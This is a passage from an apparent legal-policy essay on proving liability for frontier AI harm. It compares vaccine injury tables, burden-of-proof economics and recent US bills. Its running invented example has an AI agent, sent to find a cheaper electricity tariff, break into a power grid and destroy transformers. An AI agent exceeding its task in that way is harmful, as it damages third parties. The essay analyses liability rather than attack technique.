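A Frenchman known in the judgments as Mr W had three injections of a hepatitis B vaccine in 1998 and 1999. He developed symptoms of multiple sclerosis the month after the last injection and died in 2011. His family sued the manufacturer, although medical research had not established that the vaccine could cause the disease.

The French courts disagreed about whether the timing and the lack of family history were enough to prove a defect and causation, and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. In its *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), the Court held that a national court may find both from "serious, specific and consistent evidence" where science has reached no consensus. Such evidence might include a short interval between the injection and the disease, no personal or family history of the disease, and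 a significant number of similar reports.

But the Court held that a fixed rule under which these facts always prove causation was incompatible with the 1985 product liability directive, because the directive put the burden of proof on the claimant. The judge has to weigh the manufacturer's evidence too, and be satisfied that a defective vaccine is the most plausible explanation. EU Law Radar reproduces the question from France that the Court was answering.

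Wnukiewicz-Kozłowska and Drozdowska (2021), in *Causal Effect Relationship in Medical Cases*, approve of the ruling, which allows claims even when the prevailing view is that there is no scientific evidence of a link. But the listed facts can be much weaker evidence than they sound. Most people with multiple sclerosis, vaccinated or not, have no close relative with it, so the absence of a family history has a likelihood ratio near 1. If a country vaccinates millions of people, some will fall ill the following month by coincidence, and publicity about the first cases will produce more reports. France's highest civil court ruled against the W family that October.

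The ban on fixed presumptions came from the wording of the 1985 directive. The ban did not bind anyone outside Europe or the EU's legislators, who wrote presumptions into the directive's replacement.

### The American vaccine table

The United States has used a fixed presumption for vaccines since the 1980s. Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. An injured person files a petition against the Secretary of Health and Human Services instead of suing the manufacturer, and a special master, a kind of specialist judge, decides it without a jury. HRSA (2026), the federal agency that runs the programme, explains that a Vaccine Injury Table lists the conditions that may lead to compensation for each vaccine, and when the first symptom must appear. These are some of its entries:

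| Vaccine | Injury | First symptom after vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Tetanus | Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | Within 4 hours |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Encephalopathy, a brain injury | 5 to 15 days |
| Rotavirus | Intussusception, a blockage of the bowel | 1 to 21 days |
| Seasonal flu | Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder | 3 to 42 days |

If the petitioner proves a listed injury within its time window, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. The petitioner doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. The government can still win by proving that something unrelated to the vaccine caused the injury, but under the statute, an unknown or hypothetical cause doesn't count. This presumption is much harder to rebut than the German one, which a company can defeat by pointing to something else that could have caused the injury.

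The chance that a vaccine caused a given case of disease depends heavily on the time window. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a disease strikes one person in a million each month without any vaccine, and that a vaccine adds three cases per million in the first month and none afterwards. The vaccine then caused three of the four cases in the first month, so the chance that it caused any one of them is 75 per cent. Over a whole year there would be 12 ordinary cases and the same three extra ones, and the chance would fall to 20 per cent. A well-chosen window therefore separates probable injuries from mostly coincidental ones, but choosing it requires knowing the ordinary rate of the disease and when the extra cases appear. A short window would not have worked for the daughters of women who took DES, because their tumours appeared many years later.

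An injury that is not listed on the table is harder to prove. Under *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005), the petitioner must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused her injury. She needs a medical theory connecting the two, a logical sequence of cause and effect in her own case, and suitable timing, but she does not need published studies that confirm the link. In 2009 and 2010, special masters rejected a series of test cases claiming that vaccines had caused autism. About 5,000 families had been waiting for the outcome.

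*Vaccine injury compensation program* (Reiss, 2026) explains that an excise tax on vaccines funds the programme. The rate is $0.75 per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents (HRSA, 2025), so the tax on a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella is $2.25. Petitioners can recover medical expenses, lost wages and reasonable lawyers' fees, with up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. In exchange, manufacturers have extensive protection from lawsuits. People must use the programme before they can sue, and the Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the 1986 act bars claims over a vaccine's design.

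HRSA (2026) reports that by August 2026 the programme had received about 30,100 petitions since 1988 and decided 26,670 of them, almost exactly half in the petitioner's favour. It had paid about $5.6 billion. It compensated 11,050 people for petitions filed between 2006 and 2024, a period when more than 5 billion doses were distributed. HRSA describes this as roughly one person per million doses, but its figures give about two.

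Petitioners now win more often. In *Report from the Department of Justice*, Pearlman (2025) counts 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025, about 85 per cent of which led to compensation. But the government conceded only 592 of the 1,452 successful claims and settled another 691 without conceding them. The success rate is therefore a better measure of how readily the government pays than of how often vaccines injure people.

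Covid-19 vaccines are covered by a separate programme for emergency measures, which has a stricter standard of evidence, a one-year deadline and, so far, no table for these vaccines. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that the programme had decided 8,004 claims and paid 90 by June 2026. Some claimants had missed the deadline or sent no medical records, so the lack of a table accounts for only part of the difference.

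### Who controls the table

The Secretary can change the table by regulation, after consulting an advisory commission and the public. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration issued a rule to remove shoulder injuries, one of the most common grounds for a petition. The new administration delayed the rule. In March the health department proposed to rescind it (HHS, 2021), and shoulder injuries stayed on the table.

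Since 2025, most of the pressure has been to add injuries to the table. The Secretary is now Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines. The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026) describes a suggestion to change the table's entry on brain injuries, which currently excludes the features of autism. In January 2026, the department dismissed half the members of the advisory commission.

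In March an anti-vaccine group petitioned Kennedy to add more than 300 injuries to the vaccine injury table, which listed 47, according to Insurance Journal's *RFK Allies Petition to Add More Than 300 Injuries* (2026). Axios' *HHS pressed to expand vaccine injury table* (2026) reports that the group argues an injury qualifies if the government has merely considered it. By that reasoning, a study that found no link between a vaccine and a disease could be a reason to list the disease. George Washington University's *Public Health Law and Policy Experts Urge Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr* (2026) reports that scholars asked Kennedy to reject the petition, objecting that its evidence did not come close to justifying the change.

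The department has also been preparing an injury table for Covid-19 vaccines, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, both announced in October. The payments could reveal injuries that busy doctors now fail to report. They could also prompt many reports of coincidental illness, which would be a poor basis for new table entries unless somebody compared them with the ordinary rate of each disease.

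### Presuming that someone would have followed a warning

In 1970 a nurse at a Texas clinic gave eight-month-old Anita Reyes an oral polio vaccine, and about two weeks later the baby had polio. Nobody had told her mother that the vaccine could, very rarely, cause the disease. To win, the family had to show that a warning would have made a difference, which meant proving what her mother would have done if warned. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court presumed that the mother would have read an adequate warning and acted on it, which lawyers call the heeding presumption.

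The reasoning came from an older rule that a manufacturer that gives a warning may assume people will follow it. If that assumption protects manufacturers that warn, it seems fair to apply it against those that don't. The assumption is doubtful as a description of behaviour, since people often ignore warnings. The better argument is that the manufacturer, by staying silent, created the uncertainty about whether a warning would have been followed, and that the only other evidence is often the claimant's own testimony, given with hindsight.

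Not every court accepts the heeding presumption. Warnings about prescription drugs normally go to the doctor, so the question is whether the doctor would still have prescribed the drug after a proper warning. Victor Motus killed himself six days after starting the antidepressant Zoloft, and his widow argued that Pfizer should have warned of the risk of suicide. The federal judge in California refused to apply the presumption, and the doctor had testified that he did not read Pfizer's warnings. The widow lost, and probably would have lost even with the presumption, because Pfizer could have used that testimony to rebut it. At least one Bavarian court has been stricter, requiring certainty that a proper warning would have prevented the harm.

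Suppose the developer in the power-company example had found that its agents could exploit a flaw in a common type of grid controller, and told nobody. A heeding presumption would spare the power company from proving that it would have fixed the flaw if warned. The developer could rebut the presumption with the company's maintenance records if they showed that it had left similar flaws open for months. The presumption is more useful for a warning to the deployer, whose response is harder for the power company to prove because it knows nothing about how a stranger's business would have reacted. However, a deployer's failure to keep records may suggest that it would not have read a warning.

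### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Vaccines are unusually well suited to a table. Frontier AI meets some of the same conditions, but mostly for small and frequent harms.

| What makes the vaccine table workable | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Doctors know the types of injury | True of recurring harms such as deleted files, but not of unprecedented ones |
| Symptoms appear within a known time | Often true of an agent's own commands, but rarely of advice that somebody acts on later |
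| Millions of people receive much the same product | Many people use the same model, but with different tools and instructions, and developers replace it often |
| Trials compare people with and without the vaccine | Possible where a developer can simulate the task |
| A medical record shows who received it and when | True only if somebody kept the logs |

Presuming causation from timing could work better for AI agents than for vaccines. A log can record an agent's commands to the second, so the window for the presumption could be an hour instead of six weeks, which leaves much less room for coincidence. A developer that has kept the old model can also rerun the task to see whether the model does the same thing again.

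The greatest difference between vaccine injuries and AI harms is that nobody uses a flu vaccine to attack a third person, so the vaccine programme never has to decide whether someone misused the product. That question would come up often with AI. An injury table for AI would need an exception for deliberate misuse, but if the exception were too easy to prove, the table's presumptions would rarely apply, as can happen with the German exception.

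### What an AI injury table could list

An AI table could start with harms that happen often, leave a record and have few other likely causes. These entries are only illustrations:

| Listed harm | What the claimant proves | Time window |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or corrupted files | The agent had permission to change them | While the agent was working |
| An unauthorised payment | The agent had access to the account | Within 24 hours of its last action |
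| Damaged equipment | A command from the agent reached the controls | Within one hour |

The power company could meet the last entry if its network logs showed that the commands came from an agent. But it would gain little if the table only presumed causation, because its evidence is weakest on carelessness. The vaccine programme helps petitioners so much because it presumes causation and does not require proof of fault. A legislature would have to decide whether its AI table should do both.

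A list of AI harms should also have a standard for new entries. It could borrow the doubled-risk rule and include a harm only if there is evidence that it is more than twice as common in the window after an agent acts as it would otherwise be. The disputes over shoulder injuries and autism suggest that this standard belongs in the statute, where a new minister cannot easily change it. But developers release models much faster than manufacturers introduce vaccines, so it would have to be possible to add entries within months.

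A fund paid for by a flat tax would give developers little reason to make their agents safer, since a careless developer would pay the same per task as a careful one. The tax could instead rise with each developer's record of claims against it. Giving developers the protection from lawsuits that vaccine manufacturers have would be riskier. Society has strong reasons to keep vaccine manufacturers in business, and regulators examine each vaccine before it is sold, but they don't generally do the same for frontier models.

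Even a generous fund would be too small to cover a catastrophe. The vaccine programme has paid an average of about $150 million a year since 1988, which is less than the power company lost in one night. If developers paid a tenth of a cent per task on 12 billion tasks a year, they would contribute $12 million a year and need nearly 17 years to cover that loss.

Entries in a table also have to be based on a series of earlier injuries. The first American rotavirus vaccine went on sale in 1998, and within a year officials had received 15 reports of babies with blocked bowels. They suspended its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The injuries were serious, but the first few gave enough warning to protect nearly everyone else. If the first known failure of an AI safeguard is the release of a pathogen, there will be no earlier cases on which to base an entry. A table could include the small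 break-ins that might precede a much larger one, but most of these cause so little damage that hardly anyone would file a claim.

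## Choosing among the devices, with strict liability as the alternative

A frontier AI law could presume causation, remove the need to prove carelessness, or do both, as the American vaccine programme does. It could also use a milder device, such as an adverse inference from missing test records. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1990s. Their models leave out a great deal but help identify the facts on which the choice depends.

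### Which side can prove the point more cheaply

Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, looked for the rule that would make proof cheapest. In the simplest version of their model, both sides know what happened, and whichever side is in the right can prove it to the court at a cost. If the power company has the burden of proving carelessness, it spends money on proof only when the evidence favours it, because otherwise it has nothing to present. If the developer has the burden of proving that it took care, it spends money only when the evidence favours the developer. The burden therefore belongs on the defendant if:

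*(1 − p) × defendant's cost of proof < p × claimant's cost of proof*

Suppose that p, the chance that the evidence favours the claimant, is 30 per cent when a power company sues a developer. The developer could prove its care from its own records for $2 million, while the power company would need $20 million for experts, computing power and disputes over access. The party bearing the burden spends this money only when the evidence favours it. Putting the burden on the developer therefore costs an average of 0.7 × $2 million, or $1.4 million a case, while putting it on the power company costs 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million. At these costs, the developer should bear the burden unless p is below one in eleven.

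The formula also helps explain why claimants normally bear the burden of proof. If proof costs both sides the same, the burden belongs on the claimant whenever p is below one half, which is usually the case because most potential defendants have done nothing wrong.

Better access to evidence can change which party should bear the burden of proof in AI cases. If a court order cut the power company's cost of proof to $4 million, its average cost would fall to $1.2 million and the burden would belong on the power company again, at least before counting the order's cost to the developer. Justice O'Connor left the burden on the parents in *Schaffer* for a similar reason, since they already had a right to the school's records.

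Two of the model's assumptions fit frontier AI badly. The first is that the evidence exists, so the model doesn't cover cases where neither side could prove why an AI system acted as it did, however much they spent. The second is that p is fixed, but a developer that expects to bear the burden of proof may change p by testing more carefully and keeping better records.

### How the burden changes what developers do

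In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Louis Kaplow argues that the strength of evidence required should depend on how the requirement affects people who are still deciding how to act, whereas courts usually consider how likely it is that the defendant did wrong. Requiring less evidence deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages useful ones that a court might mistake for them.

On Kaplow's view, a probability of 50 per cent has no special status as the threshold for liability. It might be worth holding developers liable on weaker evidence if carelessness could cause a catastrophe, but the court might need stronger evidence if that rule would stop careful developers from releasing valuable models. Kaplow's argument is about how much proof to require, whereas moving the burden of persuasion changes who must supply it. A legislature can adjust both by specifying what the developer has to show in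 reply.

Antonio Bernardo, Eric Talley and Ivo Welch applied similar reasoning to presumptions in *A Theory of Legal Presumptions* (2000). In their model, a strong presumption in favour of defendants prevents lawsuits but lets defendants shirk, and a strong presumption in favour of claimants does the opposite. Moderate presumptions produce some lawsuits and some shirking. The best presumption depends on how much care matters, what lawsuits cost, and how much more easily a diligent defendant can defend itself than one that shirked.

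That difference in how easily a developer can defend itself is crucial for AI, because a presumption of carelessness rewards a developer for its safety tests only if they help it win. The table uses invented figures for how often developers would lose a claim over a $200 million break-in like the one at the power company.

| Rule | Careless developer loses | Careful developer loses | What having taken care saves, per break-in |
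|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove carelessness | 10% | 2% | $16 million |
| Presumption that a careful developer can usually rebut | 90% | 30% | $120 million |
| Presumption that almost nobody can rebut | 95% | 90% | $10 million |

A presumption like the one in the bottom row might require the developer to explain why its agent attacked the grid. By this measure, it gives a weaker incentive than leaving the burden on the claimant, although it makes developers pay far more often. A developer that expects to lose 90 per cent of its cases however careful it was gains little from being able to prove that it took care.

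But the table counts only what happens after a break-in, and the main purpose of care is to prevent one. Strict liability encourages care only because care makes a break-in less likely. Suppose a careless developer has a 2 per cent chance of such a break-in each year and a careful one has a 0.5 per cent chance. Each developer's expected annual cost is its chance of a break-in multiplied by its liability rate and the $200 million loss.

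| Rule | Careless developer pays | Careful developer pays | What care saves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove carelessness | $400,000 | $20,000 | $380,000 |
| Presumption that a careful developer can usually rebut | $3.6 million | $300,000 | $3.3 million |
| Presumption that almost nobody can rebut | $3.8 million | $900,000 | $2.9 million |
| Strict liability | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million |

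The presumption that almost nobody can rebut now looks much better, because it works nearly the same way as strict liability. Under both, a developer reduces what it pays mainly by having fewer break-ins.

Taking care removes a 1.5 per cent annual chance of losing $200 million, so it is worth $3 million a year to society. Under strict liability, it saves the developer the same amount. When the claimant must prove carelessness, the developer would not spend $1 million a year on safety work, even though that work prevents $3 million a year in expected damage. On these figures, relieving the claimant of the burden matters far more than the choice among the other three rules.

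The three rules differ more when safety work is impressive but ineffective. Suppose a file of test reports reduces the chance of a break-in only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent, but persuades courts as well as real care does. The reduction is worth $200,000 a year, and that is what the file saves the developer under strict liability. Under the presumption that careful developers can usually rebut, it saves almost $2.5 million a year, which gives the developer a strong reason to pay for paperwork. How well a rebuttable presumption works therefore depends on how well courts can recognise real care, which strict liability does not require them to do.

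All these calculations assume that the developer can pay and that the court awards the full loss, which a catastrophe may make false.

### Which device suits which gap

Deterrence is one reason to prefer a device, but the device also has to fill the gap in the claimant's proof. The table matches the devices with the four kinds of gap and shows what strict liability would contribute in each case.

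| Proof gap | First remedy | If that fails | What strict liability adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | An order to disclose | The court treats the fact as proved, or presumes it until the developer discloses | The claimant no longer needs the safety tests, but still needs logs that identify the model |
| Missing | A legal duty to keep the record | The court presumes what the record should have shown, or draws an adverse inference if the developer destroyed it | The same help with missing tests, and none with missing logs |
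| Untested | An order to run the experiment at the developer's expense | The developer must prove that a working safeguard would not have prevented the harm | The claimant need not test the safeguard, but may need to test whether the model made a difference |
| Unknown | None | The developer bears the burden of persuasion, or the element drops out of the claim | It removes the problem if the unknown fact concerns carelessness |

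A weak device has advantages when it is enough. If the only problem is that a developer refuses to hand over its safety tests, a disclosure order and the threat of an adverse inference should solve it without affecting developers that cooperate. Strict liability would go much further than that problem requires, because it removes the need to prove carelessness in every claim. If nobody knows why the model acted as it did, the only choice is whether the victim or the developer bears the loss.

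A statute can also set a sequence for the remedies. The court would first order the developer to disclose its records and rerun the break-in, and would then shift the burden of persuasion only on the points that remained unproved. This approach resembles the EU's presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult, and it would encourage developers to cooperate. However, working through each stage would take time and money.

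### The argument for strict liability

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A contractor whose explosives crack a neighbour's walls has to pay for the damage even if the contractor made no mistakes. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

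Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts or legislatures should apply strict liability to the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. A negligence claim usually depends on a particular precaution that the developer skipped. A developer that has taken every precaution a court would expect pays nothing for the remaining risk, even if it could have reduced that risk by delaying the release or doing more research.

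In the example, a careful developer still has a 0.5 per cent annual chance of a $200 million break-in. Suppose it could halve that chance by spending $400,000 a year on research into better safeguards. The research would prevent an average of $500,000 of damage a year. Under strict liability, the developer would save the full $500,000 and should do the research. Under a presumption that it could rebut 70 per cent of the time, it would save only $150,000 and should not. Few courts would call a developer careless for failing to do research whose results nobody could predict. (Weil would add punitive damages for risks too large to insure.)

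The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, turned the argument into a model bill for US states. Its accompanying July summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), calls proof of negligence or defect an "impossible burden" when the important decisions are hidden inside a few laboratories. The phrase overstates the difficulty, because the Toyota claimants won without identifying a precise fault. But they had Barr's team and access to the source code, and Toyota could not deny that the cars were its own.

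The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous. That would spare a court from deciding whether AI is in "common usage", which is an awkward question when more than a billion people use it but very few companies train frontier models. A developer would be liable without proof of fault or defect if its model caused any of the following:

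- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months. The act covers only general-purpose models that are powerful enough to do such harm and whose developers have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. Developers that contributed to the same model would each owe the full amount, then divide it among themselves. They could not argue in defense that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly, and they could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers.

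The act exempts deployers, but other laws would still apply to them. If a deployer gave an agent far more access than it needed, the victim could still sue the deployer for negligence. That limits the risk of deployers becoming careless because developers were paying.

### The arguments against it

Ramakrishnan, who proposed a malfunction doctrine for negligence, opposes strict liability. The stronger version of that doctrine has the same result as strict liability unless the developer can prove it took care. This exception gives developers a reason to be able to explain their decisions.

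Ramakrishnan's doctrine also leaves the parties more reason than strict liability does to find out what went wrong. A malfunction doctrine already gives claimants less reason to investigate, and strict liability makes this worse by removing the developer's reason to present its safety work in court. A developer could pay for a catastrophe without other developers learning how to prevent the next one. A public investigation, like those that follow air crashes, could explain what happened, but the legislature would have to provide for it separately.

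Another objection is that developers receive only part of the value that their models create. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured only about 2 per cent of the social value of their innovations. Suppose that each year an agent for managing power networks would earn its careful developer $800,000 and save the public $10 million, but carry an expected liability of $1 million. Under strict liability the developer would not release it, although society as a whole would be better off with the release.

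The developer might solve this by charging more, since customers would save so much. If it could not, a subsidy could reward the agent's benefits while victims of its failures were still compensated. The objection is also weaker when the developer is liable only for catastrophes. A careful developer with a tiny chance of causing one should expect a small annual cost, though insurance might still be expensive if nobody could estimate that chance.

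Dean Ball, who later helped to write the White House's *AI Action Plan*, is sceptical of relying on tort law at all. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that private bodies licensed by the government set safety standards that developers could choose to follow. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. Part of the appeal is that developers would know the standards before releasing a model, instead of learning years later what a jury considered reasonable.

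Ball's concern about vague standards applies more to negligence than to strict liability, which has no standard of care for a jury to invent, although damages would still be hard to predict. The proposal might do little for the developer in the grid case, because asking an agent to find a cheaper tariff is hardly misuse. It would matter much more if a terrorist used a chatbot to make a pathogen. A certified developer would then owe the victims nothing, and their protection would depend on how strict the certifying body had been. Because developers would choose among these bodies, some bodies might compete by being lenient, and the government would have to be willing to withdraw the licences of those that did.

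### What the claimant still has to prove

Strict liability removes the question of fault, but under the ARCH Act the claimant must still prove that the harm was "caused by" a frontier model.

In a negligence claim, the power company would normally have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the damage, which could mean rerunning the break-in thousands of times. Under the ARCH Act, it would only have to show that the agent was running on the developer's model and that the agent's commands burnt out the transformers. The company's own network logs should prove most of the second point.

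The first point could defeat the claim. If the logs lead only to a rented server, all three developers deny responsibility and one has deleted its records, then strict liability does not help the power company. The ARCH Act imposes no duty to keep logs, and it has no rule for missing logs and no presumption about whose model caused the harm. A burden shift like the one in *Summers v. Tice*, the case of the two hunters, could help. It might work better under strict liability, because the power company would not first have to prove that each developer had been careless.

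In the pathogen case, the parties might dispute only causation. The invented uplift trial implied only a one-in-three chance that the attack depended on the model's help, and strict liability would still require the claimant to prove causation, even though it removes the need to prove carelessness. A legislature that worries mainly about misuse would therefore need a separate rule for causation, such as liability for materially increasing the risk.

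The ARCH Act also adds a requirement to prove that the harm was catastrophic. The power company's $200 million loss is well below the $1 billion threshold, so it would have to show a "significant" disruption of critical infrastructure. The act does not define "significant". A long blackout would probably qualify, but if the company had switched to spare transformers before anyone lost power, it might have to prove negligence to recover for the same burnt equipment.

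Adding up deaths over twelve months could be even harder for an outsider. Suppose a developer's medical chatbots contribute to 100 deaths across several states in a year. Each family would have to know about the other deaths to show that the threshold had been met, but the developer might be the only one with all the incident reports. A legislature could have the court presume that the threshold was met if the developer failed to disclose its reports.

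For models with published weights, the ARCH Act limits strict liability to "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm within five years of release. The foreseeability requirement brings back some of the argument about what the developer should have known, but only for these models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill with no catastrophic threshold, addresses some of these gaps. It would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer that argued someone else had substantially altered the model would have to prove both the alteration and that it caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and ordinary instructions would not count as substantial alterations. The developer in the grid case therefore could not escape liability merely by pointing to the deployer's odd instructions.

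The companion bill would also make developers keep logs, safety tests and incident reports for at least six years after release. If they could not produce the records for the relevant period, the court could draw an adverse inference, even if the loss was accidental. This would be considerably better for claimants than Rule 37(e). But the inference applies only to the factors that help show a defect, such as the quality of the tests and safeguards. On a literal reading, missing logs would not help the power company prove whose model attacked it. In federal court, the developer could also argue that the clause is a sanction for lost data and that Rule 37(e) displaces it. Wording the clause as a presumption of defect would reduce the risk of displacement.

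The bill leaves each state's existing tests for a defect in place, so its effect on proving one depends on the state. In California, treating a model as a product would let the power company rely on *Barker*, so the developer might have to prove that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks. In a state where claimants must prove that a safer design existed, the power company would still need an expert who could describe one.

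### The bills in Congress

The most detailed U.S. federal proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee. A claimant would have to prove, on the ordinary standard of proof, that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings, broke an express warranty, or sold or distributed a defective and unreasonably dangerous system. The claimant would also have to prove causation in each case. Liability for a defective system would be strict.

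The AI LEAD Act contains a malfunction rule almost identical to section 3 of the products liability Restatement, so a court could infer a defect from the accident itself. The Act also treats a system as defective if it breaks a relevant safety law, while compliance is only evidence in the developer's favour.

However, the bill applies both of these rules to claims for careless design but not to strict liability claims. Read literally, it lets the claimant use the break-in as evidence of a defect only in a claim that also requires proof of carelessness, which would make the rule much less useful. The drafters may not have intended this, and they could correct it by adding a reference to the strict liability claim.

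The power company may not be able to sue under the bill at all. The bill lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue. Its definition of "person" includes corporations, but the section on who can sue uses "individual" instead. The findings mention harm to businesses, so a court might read the section to include companies. Otherwise, the power company could not use the bill, just as it cannot use the EU's product liability directive, and would have to rely on state law.

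A deployer could end up paying if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The Senate Judiciary Committee's bill summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, explains that the deployer would stand in for the developer and could then try to recover the money from it. This would encourage businesses to buy agents from solvent companies. But if the deployer was a small firm looking for cheaper electricity, the power company would still not get $200 million.

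The bill's basic approach has some support elsewhere in Hawley's party. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes the same four claims against developers, according to her office's summary.

Hawley's newer bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, deals specifically with hacking by AI agents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires a deliberate act, but an agent may break into a system without anyone having intended it. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm described this as a limit on using criminal law and urged Congress to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hawley had announced the bill the day before. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and Murphy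 had introduced it by 1 October.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the fullest description of the bill. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The bill would also cover operators that knew their agents would recklessly cause damage, and would let federal and state attorneys general bring cases.

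This would solve the problem of intent, but most of the power company's difficulty would remain. The company could easily show that the developer should have known about the agent's abilities, after so many intrusions by AI agents in 2026. It would still have to prove that the safeguards were unreasonable, using evidence the developer holds. Roll Call describes the standard for developers as reckless design, which would be harder to prove than a failure to use reasonable safeguards, so what the company must prove depends heavily on the bill's exact wording.

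The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the bill would amend, presents two further obstacles. It lets companies sue, which the AI LEAD Act may not, but it bars civil claims for the negligent design of software. Congress would have to make clear that the new liability overrides that bar. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also defines a victim's loss mainly as the cost of responding to an intrusion, restoring data and systems, and dealing with interrupted service. The power company might have to argue that $200 million of burnt transformers fits that definition.

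Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has gone further on fault. On 7 October 2026 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. A discussion draft is published for comment, usually before a member introduces it as a bill. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

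A power company that had never dealt with the developer is the kind of third party that would benefit. Of the three federal proposals, the CLAIM Act would do the most to relieve it of having to prove that the developer was careless.

| Proposal | Carelessness or defect | Causation | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The claimant proves carelessness, a defect or a broken warranty | The claimant proves it | No new duty |
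| Hawley–Murphy bill | The claimant proves that the safeguards were unreasonable and the developer should have known its agent could hack | The claimant proves it | No new duty announced |
| CLAIM Act draft | Reasonable care is no defence | The claimant shows that the agent caused the harm | No new duty announced |
| ARCH Act | The claimant need not prove either | The claimant proves that the model caused catastrophic harm | No new duty |
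| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | The claimant proves a defect under state law | The claimant proves it, but the developer must prove that an alteration was to blame | Six years, with an adverse inference |

None of these proposals presumes causation, although claims would most often fail on causation once claimants no longer had to prove fault. The drafters have concentrated on whether developers should pay when they were careful. In a large attack by an unidentified agent, the court might never reach that question, because the claim could fail on causation first.

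### The administration's preference for liability

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new regulation.

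Bessent's description sounds like strict liability, but existing law mostly makes creators liable for what a claimant can prove they did wrong. The developer in the invented example therefore has a financial incentive of $380,000 a year to take care, when that care is worth $3 million. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable". Ohm told the senators that some state negligence claims would probably survive. A claimant would still need the evidence to win them.

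On 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment to safety values at the White House, including "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the commitment "morally binding". It gives the power company no right to sue, but it could be useful in a negligence case as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm or face unspecified consequences. If developers had to inform the victim as well as the government, the power company could learn promptly whose model had attacked it.

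The White House had been more cautious about liability in March. The Fulcrum reports that the administration, in its national framework for AI, opposed holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools and urged Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. By contrast, LawAI, a legal research organisation, had warned senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse.

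If Congress adopted the March position, the outcome of the power company's case could depend on the meaning of "misuse". Congress could limit the danger by making the developer prove misuse, since the developer may hold the only copy of the deployer's instructions.

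## Choosing the trigger for a claim about catastrophic risk

The ARCH Act would hold a developer liable without fault, but only after a catastrophe, when the developer may already be bankrupt. A legislature can make a presumption or a shifted burden apply earlier by choosing an earlier trigger, such as a small break-in, a missed safety report or even a large training run. The EU's product directive has triggers such as an "obvious malfunction", but they apply only after someone has suffered damage.

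The claim is that a developer carelessly risked a catastrophe. The claimant might be a victim, like the power company, or a state attorney general who sues while the harm is still small.

### Five tests for a trigger

A good trigger would pass five tests:

- An outsider can observe it.
- It is much more common among careless developers than careful ones.
- It is hard to game, so a developer can avoid it only by becoming safer.
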